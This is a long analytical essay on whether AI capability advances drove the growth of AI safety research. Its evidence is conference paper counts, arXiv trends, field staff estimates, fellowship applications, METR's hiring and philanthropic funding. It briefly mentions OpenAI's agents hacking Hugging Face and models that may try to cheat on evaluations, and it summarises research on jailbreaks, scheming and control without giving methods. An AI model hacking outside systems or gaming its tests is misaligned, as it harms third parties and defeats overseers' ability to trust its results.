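Submission deadlines explain most of the delay between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the apparent response in 2024. ICLR (2022) required full papers for its 2023 conference by 28 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. That conference supplied 1,573 of the 6,619 papers in the 2023 row, so almost a quarter of them could not have been responses to ChatGPT. The ICML deadline was 26 January 2023, which gave authors eight weeks, including Christmas. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2023) set a deadline of 17 May, two months after GPT-4.

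ICLR, the first of the 2024 conferences, closed submissions on 28 September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release and six after GPT-4's (ICLR, 2023). The other two took submissions in the first half of 2024. Every paper in the 2024 row could therefore have begun as a reaction to ChatGPT, while few in the 2023 row could have. It should take researchers about ten to eighteen months to notice a new system, finish or drop their current work, and write a paper about it.

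The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used a broader definition of safety. It trained a model to recognise anything related to AI safety across a corpus of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, with growth of 312% over the period and an especially big jump in 2023, a year before the jump at the conferences. The difference might be due to the broader definition or to the inclusion of outlets that publish faster than conferences.

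In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that yearly output had been growing since 2016. Their search ended on 1 November 2023 and used words like "safe", "robust" and "align". The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, for instance how to train a classifier when some of the training labels are wrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the growth came partly from the spread of deep learning in general. For papers about mislabelled data, that is much more plausible than interest in safety prompted by AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016.

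It is easy to find a famous event near any bend in a curve. Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, ran into this problem with monthly submissions to arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science (Contaldi 2026). Submissions had grown by about 9% a year for three decades. Contaldi fitted a line to the logarithm of the monthly counts (steady percentage growth is a straight line on that scale), adjusted for seasons, weekdays and the pandemic, and then searched month by month for the points where a change of slope would most improve the fit. The search penalized each additional parameter to avoid finding bends everywhere.

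Allowing for one break in the trend after the pandemic, the best estimate of its date was the turn of 2022 to 2023, with a plausible range of October 2022 to February 2023. ChatGPT's release falls near the middle of that range, but further analysis complicated this result.

With two breaks allowed, the model fitted considerably better, even after the penalty. The second break fell between December 2025 and February 2026, and the first moved back to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. Mid-2022 was also when submissions were coming out of a slump after the pandemic, and Contaldi concluded that the first break could not be separated from that recovery. (An AI agent did the data retrieval and statistics and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction, in under four hours.)

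All of the faster growth after 2022 came from computer science and AI. Papers with no computer science listing kept growing at 8% a year until late 2025, while papers listed under artificial intelligence grew at 47%. So AI research was booming, and the boom may have started before the release of ChatGPT, which most people would name as its cause.

Contaldi fitted the model to monthly figures from 2010 onwards and could not date the first break precisely. The tracker has only eight yearly figures. In these, safety's share rose much faster after the 2023 conferences than before, and the deadlines are compatible with ChatGPT as the cause. But the yearly figures aren't enough to tell whether the cause was ChatGPT, GPT-4 or something else that happened in 2023.

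Contaldi links the second break, after which the number of mathematics papers doubled within a year, to AI agents that can carry out much of a research project. If agents also wrote many of the 999 safety papers of 2026, that count would be weaker evidence of human interest than the 2024 count. But arXiv's artificial intelligence and language categories did not surge in this way in 2026, and agents would raise safety's share of accepted papers only if they helped safety research more than the rest of machine learning.

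### What else fits the dates

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers the numerical weights of its language model LLaMA. That July, ten weeks before the ICLR deadline, it let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2. OpenAI had kept the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to itself. Researchers need the weights to trace what goes on inside a model, and to use many of the automatic methods for finding prompts that defeat its safeguards. A laboratory that could not do such work on a good chatbot in 2022 could do it on rented chips in the autumn of 2023.

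Downloadable models could have caused much of the 2024 jump even if no one had become more worried. Whether that counts as a wake-up effect depends partly on the definition, since an AI result can also change someone's work by giving them a system to experiment on. It would be a different effect from the one Hinton and Bengio describe.

The public warnings of 2023 also fit the timing. The pause letter came out in March and the Statement on AI Risk in May, so a doctoral student choosing a topic that summer had heard from the field's most famous people that safety mattered.

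Safety's share could also have risen because language models were taking up more of the conferences. If one in ten language-model papers always concerns safety, and language-model papers go from a tenth of all papers to a third, then safety papers about language models go from 1% of the total to over 3% without any increase in interest in safety. By Contaldi's figures, arXiv's main category for language research grew by 44% a year between 2022 and late 2025, compared with 24% for all of computer science. That difference would raise the category's share by about a sixth each year, whereas safety's share nearly tripled in one year. But many language-model papers appear in other categories, so the real shift toward language models was probably larger. The share of language-model papers that concern safety, year by year, would be more informative.

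Relabelling can also raise the count of safety papers, because work can be reclassified as safety while staying much the same. Silva's rules build in some of this. Research on adversarial robustness studies how a system stands up to inputs designed to fool it, and Silva counts it as reliability when the system is a narrow vision model and as safety when it is a large language model. The rule is defensible, since a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon is more serious than a misread photograph. But someone who spent 2021 making image classifiers mistake one object for another, and 2024 making chatbots give forbidden answers, would appear as a new arrival in safety even though they may have changed only the target.

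Authors also relabel their own work. Both counts rely on titles and abstracts, where researchers explain why their work matters. Once "safety" and "alignment" became respectable words, authors had good reason to use them for what they would previously have described as work on reliability or control.

Silva also compared the labels with those from an earlier project by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition. The two projects mostly agreed about ethics. But of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva's model labeled only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as ordinary machine learning.

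Relabelled attacks on models can't explain all of the growth, however. Interpretability, counted together with the much smaller category of monitoring, grew from about 19 papers in 2020 to more than 400 in 2025. Its share of Silva's safety papers fell from 56% to a third, but its share of everything the ten conferences accepted rose from about 0.3% to 2%. The line between interpretability and older research on explaining a model's decisions is also blurred, but Silva's rule for interpretability does not depend on whether the model is a chatbot. So even without the attacks, safety research grew several times faster than the conferences.

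### What the new papers are about, and who wrote them

Most of the new work involves attacking language models or constraining them. Between 2020 and 2025, research on attacks, defences, removing unwanted abilities and assessing threats rose from 18% to 60% of Silva's safety papers. Red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), alignment training and safeguards expanded as companies released chatbots. Red-teaming, alignment training and interpretability together account for 72% of the safety papers over the six years.

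Agent foundations, the abstract theory of how an ideal agent would reason and behave, was closest to the alignment work that came before large language models. Its share of safety papers fell from 18% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, because it grew only from about six papers to about eight while the total grew much faster.

Papers on the subjects closest to the fear of catastrophe are also rare. In Silva's count, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers are about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, biological risk, or control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to). The tracker has more of them, with 55 on dangerous abilities and 34 on scheming, and almost all are recent. A lot of this work appears outside conferences, in reports, preprints and blog posts. But if fear had driven most of the new authors into the field, more of them would probably have written about these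 subjects.

(The counts disagree about the early field. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, while in Silva's count interpretability was already more than half of safety research in 2020. With around 30 papers a year, a few decisions about what to include can change which subject comes first.)

The tracker's makers also searched the full texts for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to at least one of these. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved did. The organised safety community's output grew 30-fold, but its share of the field fell from over half to about 16%, as papers with no detected connection rose from 4 to 804. The makers estimate that the search missed perhaps one affiliation in ten, and their list of organisations can't be complete, but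 doubling the 150 would still leave more than two-thirds of the papers without a connection.

Philanthropic funding is less likely to be the main cause of the growth in safety papers, because most of the acknowledgements don't name a philanthropic funder. Among those that do, Open Philanthropy is thanked far more often than any other. Most of the new papers come from people who were never part of the safety community but took up its subjects.

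ETO's *AI safety*, a page of country statistics that uses the same very broad definition as before, shows that the number of AI safety papers grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India between 2019 and 2024. India started from very little, and research of every kind may have been expanding there. Still, the field would not show this pattern if it had grown only by recruiting through a few organisations in San Francisco, Berkeley and London.

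It is hard to tell why the newcomers came, because papers rarely reveal their authors' fears. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that a former quantitative trader compiled in 2026. The trader started with about 350 known safety papers, gathered those that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out and summarise the ones that were really about safety. The trader concluded that most were not substantive, and that the vast majority came from people playing "the university/academic game" of publishing novel papers to get cited and hired. Language models are so complicated that they provide an enormous number of fun projects.

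That is one newcomer's impression, and it is a bit harsh, since a paper written to advance a career can still make a system safer. But it matches Krueger's memory that most newcomers after GPT-3 were not thinking about extinction. It also fits the subjects that grew. A new attack on a chatbot makes a good paper because the author can quickly measure how often it succeeds, and the next author can try to beat that rate.

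The counts miss some safety research done inside companies. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They found some evidence that these institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding results for competitive reasons. A researcher who moves from a university to a company's safety team after a frightening result could stop publishing in the proceedings altogether.

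### Safety grew and ethics did not

Research on AI ethics offers a comparison, since its researchers publish at the same conferences and studied many of the same new systems. It covers harms to people from AI systems, usually ones already in use, and includes work on discrimination, privacy and accountability. In Silva's count, ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. In 2020 there were 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers. By 2025 safety was slightly ahead, with 1,282 papers to 1,213 on ethics.

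Research on racial harm also grew much more slowly than safety research. Silva found 17 ethics papers focused on race in 2020 and 69 in 2025, a fourfold rise, while the number of safety papers rose 38-fold. Race stayed at 5–7% of ethics research. More than half of the race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none mentions Black communities.

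Silva acknowledges that this follows partly from the definitions, because a paper on a chatbot's racial bias is normally classed as ethics under the rules. Silva therefore also looked at the vocabulary of the abstracts, regardless of the papers' class. Only 3 of 254 race-focused papers described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others studied harm caused by safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

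Silva argues that the dominant idea of safety treats some people's harms as catastrophe and other people's as bias, and traces this to the movement's intellectual roots. The counts are evidence that the two kinds of harm are studied separately, but not that those roots are the reason. In the sample Strauss and colleagues studied, company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to bias waned and was left to universities. The researchers explain this partly by commercial incentives, since alignment makes a better product and a finding of bias is mostly a liability, and partly by ideas about existential risk.

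The comparison is evidence against the view that safety research grew simply because researchers had new systems to study. Ethics researchers had the same systems and used them, but ethics research did not boom. The number of race-focused papers about generative models rose from 1 in 2020 to about 37 in 2025, which accounts for most of the growth in research on racial harm. Even with these papers, research on racial harm only kept pace with the rest of ethics.

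Comparing safety papers with ethics papers is imperfect, because ethics researchers already had plenty to study in 2020, including face recognition, hiring software and medical algorithms. ChatGPT was one more system for them to study. Safety, in the narrow sense used in these counts, is about highly capable systems, and outsiders could use hardly any of those before 2022, so ChatGPT's release would have made a much bigger difference to safety research.

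## Counts of people, organisations and applicants

A count of people with full-time jobs in AI safety ought to be a better test of the wake-up effect than a count of papers, because taking such a job is a bigger commitment than writing one safety paper and then going back to computer vision. But people are harder to count, because nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers.

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated how many people work on AI safety. In 2022 he listed the organisations he knew of in the field, estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety, and added up the results. He counted in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. He got about 300 for technical research and 100 for non-technical work such as policy and governance. His second attempt, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), used the same approach. For each organisation he looked at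 the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He got about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

On these figures, technical staff grew by 26% a year, non-technical staff by 71%, and the two together by 40%. A field that almost triples in the three years around ChatGPT sounds like one that has woken up. But the 2025 post itself fits a growth rate of only 21% a year to technical staff since 2010, and about 30% to non-technical staff. (The 30% is hard to interpret, because it comes from a straight line, and a straight line has no constant percentage growth.)

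The rates differ mainly because McAleese's 2025 list includes groups that existed in 2022 but that he had left out at the time. The list's 2022 figures add up to 386 technical and 294 non-technical staff, compared with 300 and 100 in his original count. From these higher totals, technical staff grew by 16% a year and non-technical staff by 18%.

Those lower rates probably understate growth, though. The 2025 list gives each organisation its current staff in every year since it began, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company started. One reader who was around in 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people in the world were doing such research then. McAleese's curve shows about 50, and he agreed that this was too high. The technical field probably grew by between 16% and 26% a year.

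For non-technical work, his range is too wide to be much of an estimate. The count depends heavily on how he treats broad institutes. He counted about 4 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A member of the centre then told him that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

McAleese's 2022 model comes closer to a counterfactual. He fitted it before ChatGPT came out, and it predicted 484 technical staff in 2025. The actual figure was 604, 120 more than predicted. Much of the excess could be people he missed in 2022 rather than a wake-up effect, because the 2025 list has 86 more technical staff for 2022 than he counted then.

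### When the organisations started

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a founding date for every entry, and these dates are more reliable than the staff estimates. The table sorts the entries by founding date. All staff figures are for 2025.

| Founding year | Technical groups | Their staff | Non-technical groups | Their staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 5 | 56 | 6 | 49 |
| 2016–2019 | 8 | 78 | 11 | 163 |
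| 2020 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| 2021 | 9 | 110 | 2 | 26 |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 | 4 | 41 |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 7 | 88 |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 11 | 96 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 24 | 2 | 11 |

The number of new technical groups began to rise in 2021, the year after GPT-3. Nearly all of the 14 founded in 2022 must predate ChatGPT, which came out late that year. Another 10 were founded in 2023 and 15 in 2024, so there was not much of a jump after ChatGPT. This timing fits Krueger's memory that interest in alignment surged in 2020 and that serious worry spread over the next two years. It also fits the money available, since 2021 was a good year for donors who held cryptocurrency.

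The growth in non-technical groups matches the timing of ChatGPT's release much more closely. Eleven began in the four years from 2019 to 2022, and 18 began in 2023 and 2024. The British and American safety institutes and the European AI Office employ 85 of the 184 non-technical staff at groups founded in those last two years, and the British institute has another 50 technical staff. So a few political decisions produced much of the increase in staff. At least one of those decisions had origins before ChatGPT, because the European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021.

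The number of safety papers at the big conferences jumped in 2024, about three years after the number of technical groups began to climb. The two counts probably cover different people. Most recent safety papers have no detectable tie to a known safety organisation, so an academic who took up the subject because of ChatGPT would usually appear in the paper counts but not in McAleese's list.

The list could also hide a burst of hiring at organisations that already existed. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired half of their 70 safety researchers after ChatGPT, the 2025 method would still count all of them from the years the companies were founded, 2021 and 2010. The 2022 method would not have done much better, since it assumed that each organisation grew linearly from its founding to the present. McAleese's smooth curves are therefore weak evidence that growth was smooth. The company figures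 are also uncertain. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how low both companies' numbers were.

Some founding dates are wrong or debatable. The list dates David Krueger's 15-person group at Cambridge to 2016, when he was still a student in Montreal. It gives 2023 for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and whether they could be dangerous, although its founder left OpenAI to start that work in 2022. Moving METR's 31 people back a year would raise the 2022 figure to 153 and cut the 2023 figure to 105, turning the small rise between those years into a large fall.

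Missing organisations could also create a false jump. A list compiled in 2025 will tend to omit groups that opened and closed long before, which makes the early years look emptier than they were. McAleese records only three closures of technical groups, all in 2024. New groups are also easy to miss, which would hide recent growth. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always go upwards, and inferred that he was probably still undercounting by 50–100%. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the field at "several thousand people" when it includes researchers at universities and the major AI companies.

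Even a clear rise in safety staff might not mean that safety was growing as a share of the AI field. A reader of McAleese's post compared his curve with a chart of AI capabilities researchers, and estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, safety's share of people in the field was falling even though its share of conference papers rose.

### Applications to training programmes

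McAleese's count stops in September 2025, before any of the results of 2026. Applications to training programmes should show a reaction sooner, because applying takes much less time than changing jobs and does not require anyone else to agree. Other signs of interest that take little effort have grown faster than staff. By McAleese's count, the number of researchers with "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profile rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, or about 88% a year, but anyone can add the tag in a minute.

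MATS, the largest of the technical programmes, pairs each newcomer with an experienced researcher for a 12-week project. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 essay by the founder of an AI safety organisation, reports that applications to become a MATS fellow are growing 1.8-fold a year and applications to mentor 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers working in the field is growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of applicants would grow almost sixfold in three years, while the number of researchers would about double. The author calls the essay mostly "hot takes" and has a stake in the subject. The essay also links to McAleese's post, so its figure for working researchers may not be independent of his.

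The two rates could differ this much even if every applicant were serious. One person can apply to five programmes and count five times. To be hired, they need an employer with money, a vacancy and a supervisor, and they may first have to finish a degree or fellowship. A MATS project can lead to an extension of six to twelve months, so someone who applied in early 2026 might not enter a staff count until 2027 or later.

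Even application counts can't yet reflect the latest results. MATS closed applications for its most recent round on 6 September 2026, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution two days later, and the Riemann proof followed in November, so nobody in that round can have been responding to either.

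Intake figures mostly measure how many places there are. MATS has grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, according to *BlueDot Stories*, a podcast from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. That growth needed donors to pay for the places and mentors to supervise the fellows. A larger programme is also better known, so adding places can bring in more applications from people who were already interested.

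Pay is a less likely explanation for the growth at MATS. Its eighth cohort received a stipend of $12,000. The cohort that starts in January 2027 will get $1,250 a week for 12 weeks, or $15,000, plus housing and a computing budget. A rise of a quarter over several cohorts can't by itself explain applications that nearly double every year. But there are now more well-paid programmes, and someone might reasonably apply to them without having been impressed by AI results. cleverhack lists the Astra Fellowship, which pays $8,400 a month for five months, and a MATS residency with a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 for up to 30 researchers a year.

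Changes in a programme's acceptance rate can show whether interest has grown faster than the number of places. cleverhack repeats a May 2026 estimate that the selective full-time programmes accept 3–10% of applicants and the part-time remote ones about 20%. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which Anthropic runs to train outside researchers, accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or somewhere over 30 people. Applicants therefore far outnumber places, but an acceptance rate from a single year can't show whether that gap widened after a particular result. That would require the number of applications, the number of places and the stipend for each round of each programme.

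By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of staff McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Most of them cannot have gone on to jobs at the organisations he listed unless those organisations expanded greatly.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out what was slowing hiring. The main obstacle at technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise newcomers. Each can mentor only a few juniors before supervision suffers, so even organisations that have the money hire very selectively. They want researchers who can work alone from the start, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Some large organisations had room for more people but could not get approval for the posts.

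MATS stands to gain from this diagnosis, because it trains the juniors and asked for donations in the same report. The shortage of mentors also seems to conflict with the claim that applications to mentor at MATS more than double every year. Both could be true if many would-be mentors are not senior enough, or if experienced people will supervise a fellow for three months but not manage an employee for years.

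AI progress may be making it harder for newcomers to enter AI safety. The interviewees found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code. They expected to need fewer junior people to run experiments within two to five years. An impressive result could therefore attract more applicants while reducing the junior jobs open to them.

None of these figures show why anyone applied. A programme could ask applicants when they first considered the field and what prompted them, and list AI results as a possible answer alongside courses, friends, books and job prospects. Without these answers, a surge in applications after ChatGPT would look the same whether it came from alarm, curiosity or a shortage of other jobs.

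### METR's shortage of staff

METR has drawn wide attention but struggles to hire. By the summer of 2026, governments, companies and even religious groups were asking it for help in understanding AI. Business Insider visited its Berkeley office on the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The resulting article, which 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) retells in Chinese, describes a staff of 35 and vacancies that paid up to $503,000 a year. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she would like a team many times larger and could raise the money for it, but lacked qualified people. One of her researchers, Neev Parikh, said he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as many.

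METR's *Updates* page reports that the organisation raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, or about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 staff. McAleese had put METR at 31 full-time equivalents in 2025, so it had grown by perhaps four people in about a year.

Advertised pay was still rising, as far as different jobs can be compared. An older list of vacancies at METR offered up to $420,000 for senior research posts. In September 2026 Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, mocked a new posting that offered $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating computer break-ins. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies. But METR does not offer shares, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing AI company.

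METR did have applicants. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" for several good hires, including researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. METR wrote the report for its supporters, which gave it a reason to sound cheerful. But the report doesn't really contradict what Barnes told Business Insider a few weeks later, because an organisation can have plenty of candidates and still find very few who can design a test for a model that may be trying to cheat on it.

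Many of the people METR hired were not new to AI safety. One long-standing member of the AI safety community looked through its staff list and recognised about half the names as people who had been around for four to eight years. Those people would probably be doing similar work if METR did not exist, and most of them must have entered the field before ChatGPT.

One of METR's newest recruits came from another safety team, so the move didn't add anyone to the field. Benton (2026) explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, saying that AI was improving extremely fast, that competition pushed every leading company to underinvest in safety, and that incidents like the Hugging Face attack were becoming more worrying. Capability progress was therefore part of Benton's reason for moving, but no single result was.

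METR's president, Chris Painter, thought that more people might leave AI companies for METR if there were a clear system of regulation. He told Business Insider that the field could then grow very quickly.

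## What funders did, and the reasons they gave

METR's founder said in 2026 that she could raise the money for a much larger team but could not find the people. Safety groups had not always found money so easily. Funders' records help explain what changed, because they show the date and amount of each grant and often include a reason published at the time. Those reasons deserve some skepticism, since funders also write them to attract applicants, staff and other donors.

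### Before ChatGPT

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial to the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the pause letter eight years later. He said he gave it because leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and he agreed, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Many of them had just signed an open letter saying so. Musk had also just attended the institute's conference on the future of AI, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre he already advised. The institute spent the gift on 37 projects, as Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported, and Open Philanthropy added money of its own.

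Musk was therefore responding to advocacy, and he was already worried before the conference. But the announcement mentioned that AI research was progressing steadily, so capability results may have influenced him indirectly, through the researchers who signed the letter.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began working on AI safety in 2015 and made it a major priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it at the time, explained the decision in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Without that estimate, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one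 of the foundation's causes, but not such a high priority.

The estimate depended partly on capability results. Karnofsky noted that the error rate in the photograph contest AlexNet had won fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. He also listed speech recognition, DeepMind's Atari player and AlphaGo. He was impressed that one general method, deep learning, had worked on all of these, which suggested that a few more breakthroughs of the same kind might be enough. But he gave more weight to long conversations with three young researchers who were his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI, and the list did not look especially long.

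AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended less than two months before that post, but it probably didn't prompt the decision. Karnofsky had been investigating the question for a year, and he thought it debatable whether AlphaGo's win was surprising, given how much money and hardware had gone into it. He would very likely have made the same decision if AlphaGo had lost, but probably not if deep learning had stalled in 2012. Coefficient Giving's later *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* also attributes the 10% estimate partly to the rate of progress at the time, without singling out a result.

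The other reasons had little to do with AI's capabilities. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that he had long thought the cause important and neglected, and that his biggest doubt was whether anyone could do useful work on it so early. Talking to researchers about open technical problems had reduced that doubt. The cause still looked neglected partly because Musk was by then putting his time and money into OpenAI. He also acknowledged that he, Karnofsky, might be in an echo chamber of close advisers and fellow effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time).

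### After GPT-4

Open Philanthropy's two calls for proposals in November 2023 are the clearest case of a funder naming a result. Cotra (2023) opened *Two New Requests for Proposals* by citing "surprisingly rapid progress" in large language models like GPT-4. One call was for research on how such models were affecting the world, and the other was for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

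Open Philanthropy issued the calls in response to the disagreement GPT-4 had caused. According to its benchmark call, some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others thought the models were overhyped. Existing tests could not show who was right, so the foundation wanted tests realistic enough that a high score would worry a sceptic and a low score would reassure someone who feared an imminent catastrophe. GPT-4 thus led the foundation to fund work on finding out how dangerous AI was, a more cautious response than Hinton's or Bengio's.

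It had given $25 million through the benchmark call by July 2024. It recognised that better tests might help companies build dangerous AI sooner, and went ahead after consulting researchers about that risk.

Governments also began to pay for safety work in 2023. That April, five months after ChatGPT's release, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. It gave ChatGPT as an example. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. The timing of this funding fits a reaction to ChatGPT better than the timing of any of the philanthropic grants, and no British government had spent close to this much on the subject before. But ministers also wanted Britain to build and adopt AI, so the £100 million was partly industrial policy.

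### The yearly totals

Coefficient Giving has published totals for recent years. Its technical AI safety team makes research grants, and its wider portfolio also includes security and field-building, meaning training programmes and other ways of bringing people into the field.

| Year | Technical safety team | Wider AI safety portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
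| 2026 | no total yet | over $1 billion expected |

The first column comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and the second from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

In 2024, the year after GPT-4 was released, the largest private funder in the field spent only $46 million on technical safety research. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, later called that a slow start. The number of safety papers at the big conferences had already jumped by 2024, but grants did not start growing steeply until 2025.

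Berger attributes the 2025 grantmaking to better AI, which had made experimental safety research easier. Researchers now had promising projects but lacked money and people, so the technical team put out a detailed call for proposals and made more than 200 grants that year. On this account, AI results drew funding by giving researchers systems to experiment on.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* predicted that 2025 would bring the most capable AI system in history, perhaps several times over, and that this would require only the steady progress of the last few years, not spectacular breakthroughs. The foundation was planning around a trend, as Karnofsky had in 2016, rather than reacting to a single result.

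Berger's views changed more slowly than his colleagues'. He joined the foundation to work on global health, and at first doubted that AI safety was as important or as tractable as they thought. In the letter, dated March 2026, he writes that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down. It didn't, and he was struck by how much more accurate the people with short timelines had been. He cites new models from Anthropic and Google and two measures of AI capability, but seeing progress continue year after year seems to have influenced him more than any one of them.

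The letter also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Two months later, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving expected about $1 billion of AI grants that year from the organization's main funding partner alone. The grantmaker's recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, opens with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Given the dates, Mythos could have caused the change of plan, but the March letter already described Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation as eager to give faster, and Coefficient Giving spent the spring speeding up its approvals. The post's opening is also weak evidence that Mythos was the cause, because a job advertisement is likely to open with the most alarming recent news.

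(The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came in July, too late to explain the billion-dollar forecast. It may have helped particular groups. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across the AI portfolio in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.)

By September, Coefficient Giving was giving two main reasons for the expansion. One was shorter timelines. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking attributed their own shorter timelines largely to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, daily use of the tools and AI companies' revenue growth. The other reason was that it expected a wave of new donors and wanted safety organisations to grow early enough to use the money. It had recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Twelve days after the first conversation, it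 also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on safety.

Part of the growth would have happened anyway, because Coefficient Giving was spending more on everything. It gave away just over $1 billion in 2025 and was on track for $2 billion in 2026. Outside the AI portfolio, its spending rose by about half, from roughly $650 million to $1 billion. At that rate, AI safety would have received about $540 million in 2026, roughly $460 million less than forecast. These figures are rounded and the 2026 ones are forecasts, but AI safety's share of the total went from about a third to about half in a year, which is good evidence of a change in priorities.

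### The collapse of FTX

FTX's collapse makes a comparison of grants in 2022 and 2023 nearly useless for judging how ChatGPT affected funding. The exchange went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Its foundation had opened a fund that February with AI safety among its main causes, and by the summer had committed more than $100 million across all its causes.

The loss of FTX's money makes it hard to tell how ChatGPT affected funding for AI safety. As an invented example, suppose FTX gave safety groups $50 million in 2022 and everyone else gave $100 million. In 2023 FTX gave nothing and everyone else gave $130 million. Total funding fell by 13%, which looks as if ChatGPT put donors off. Leaving FTX out of both years gives a 30% rise, which looks as if ChatGPT prompted donors to give more. But if $20 million of the new money went to groups that had lost FTX funding,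 only $10 million could be a response to ChatGPT. Even that figure is uncertain, because the other donors may have given less in 2022 while FTX was paying for projects they would otherwise have funded.

Grant records can also overstate how much money charities had to spend. A list of awards can include money that FTX promised and never paid. Charities also had to worry that FTX's bankruptcy estate would ask for money back, so a group with a large grant might have been afraid to spend it.

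FTX's collapse also affected donors who had nothing to do with the company. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the champion of effective altruism, and according to Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026), the scandal nearly discredited the movement. Some people who were alarmed by ChatGPT may have kept their distance from safety charities for that reason. Separately, Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022 and then nearly tripled in 2023, which would have changed how much Moskovitz and Tuna could give, to the extent that their fortune was still in Meta shares.

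A longer comparison, say from 2021 to 2024, avoids the year in which FTX was giving, but not the cryptocurrency boom of 2021 or the rescue grants of 2023. FTX affected the growth since 2024 much less, but by then so many AI results had appeared that the growth can't be credited to ChatGPT in particular.

### Donors who got rich from AI

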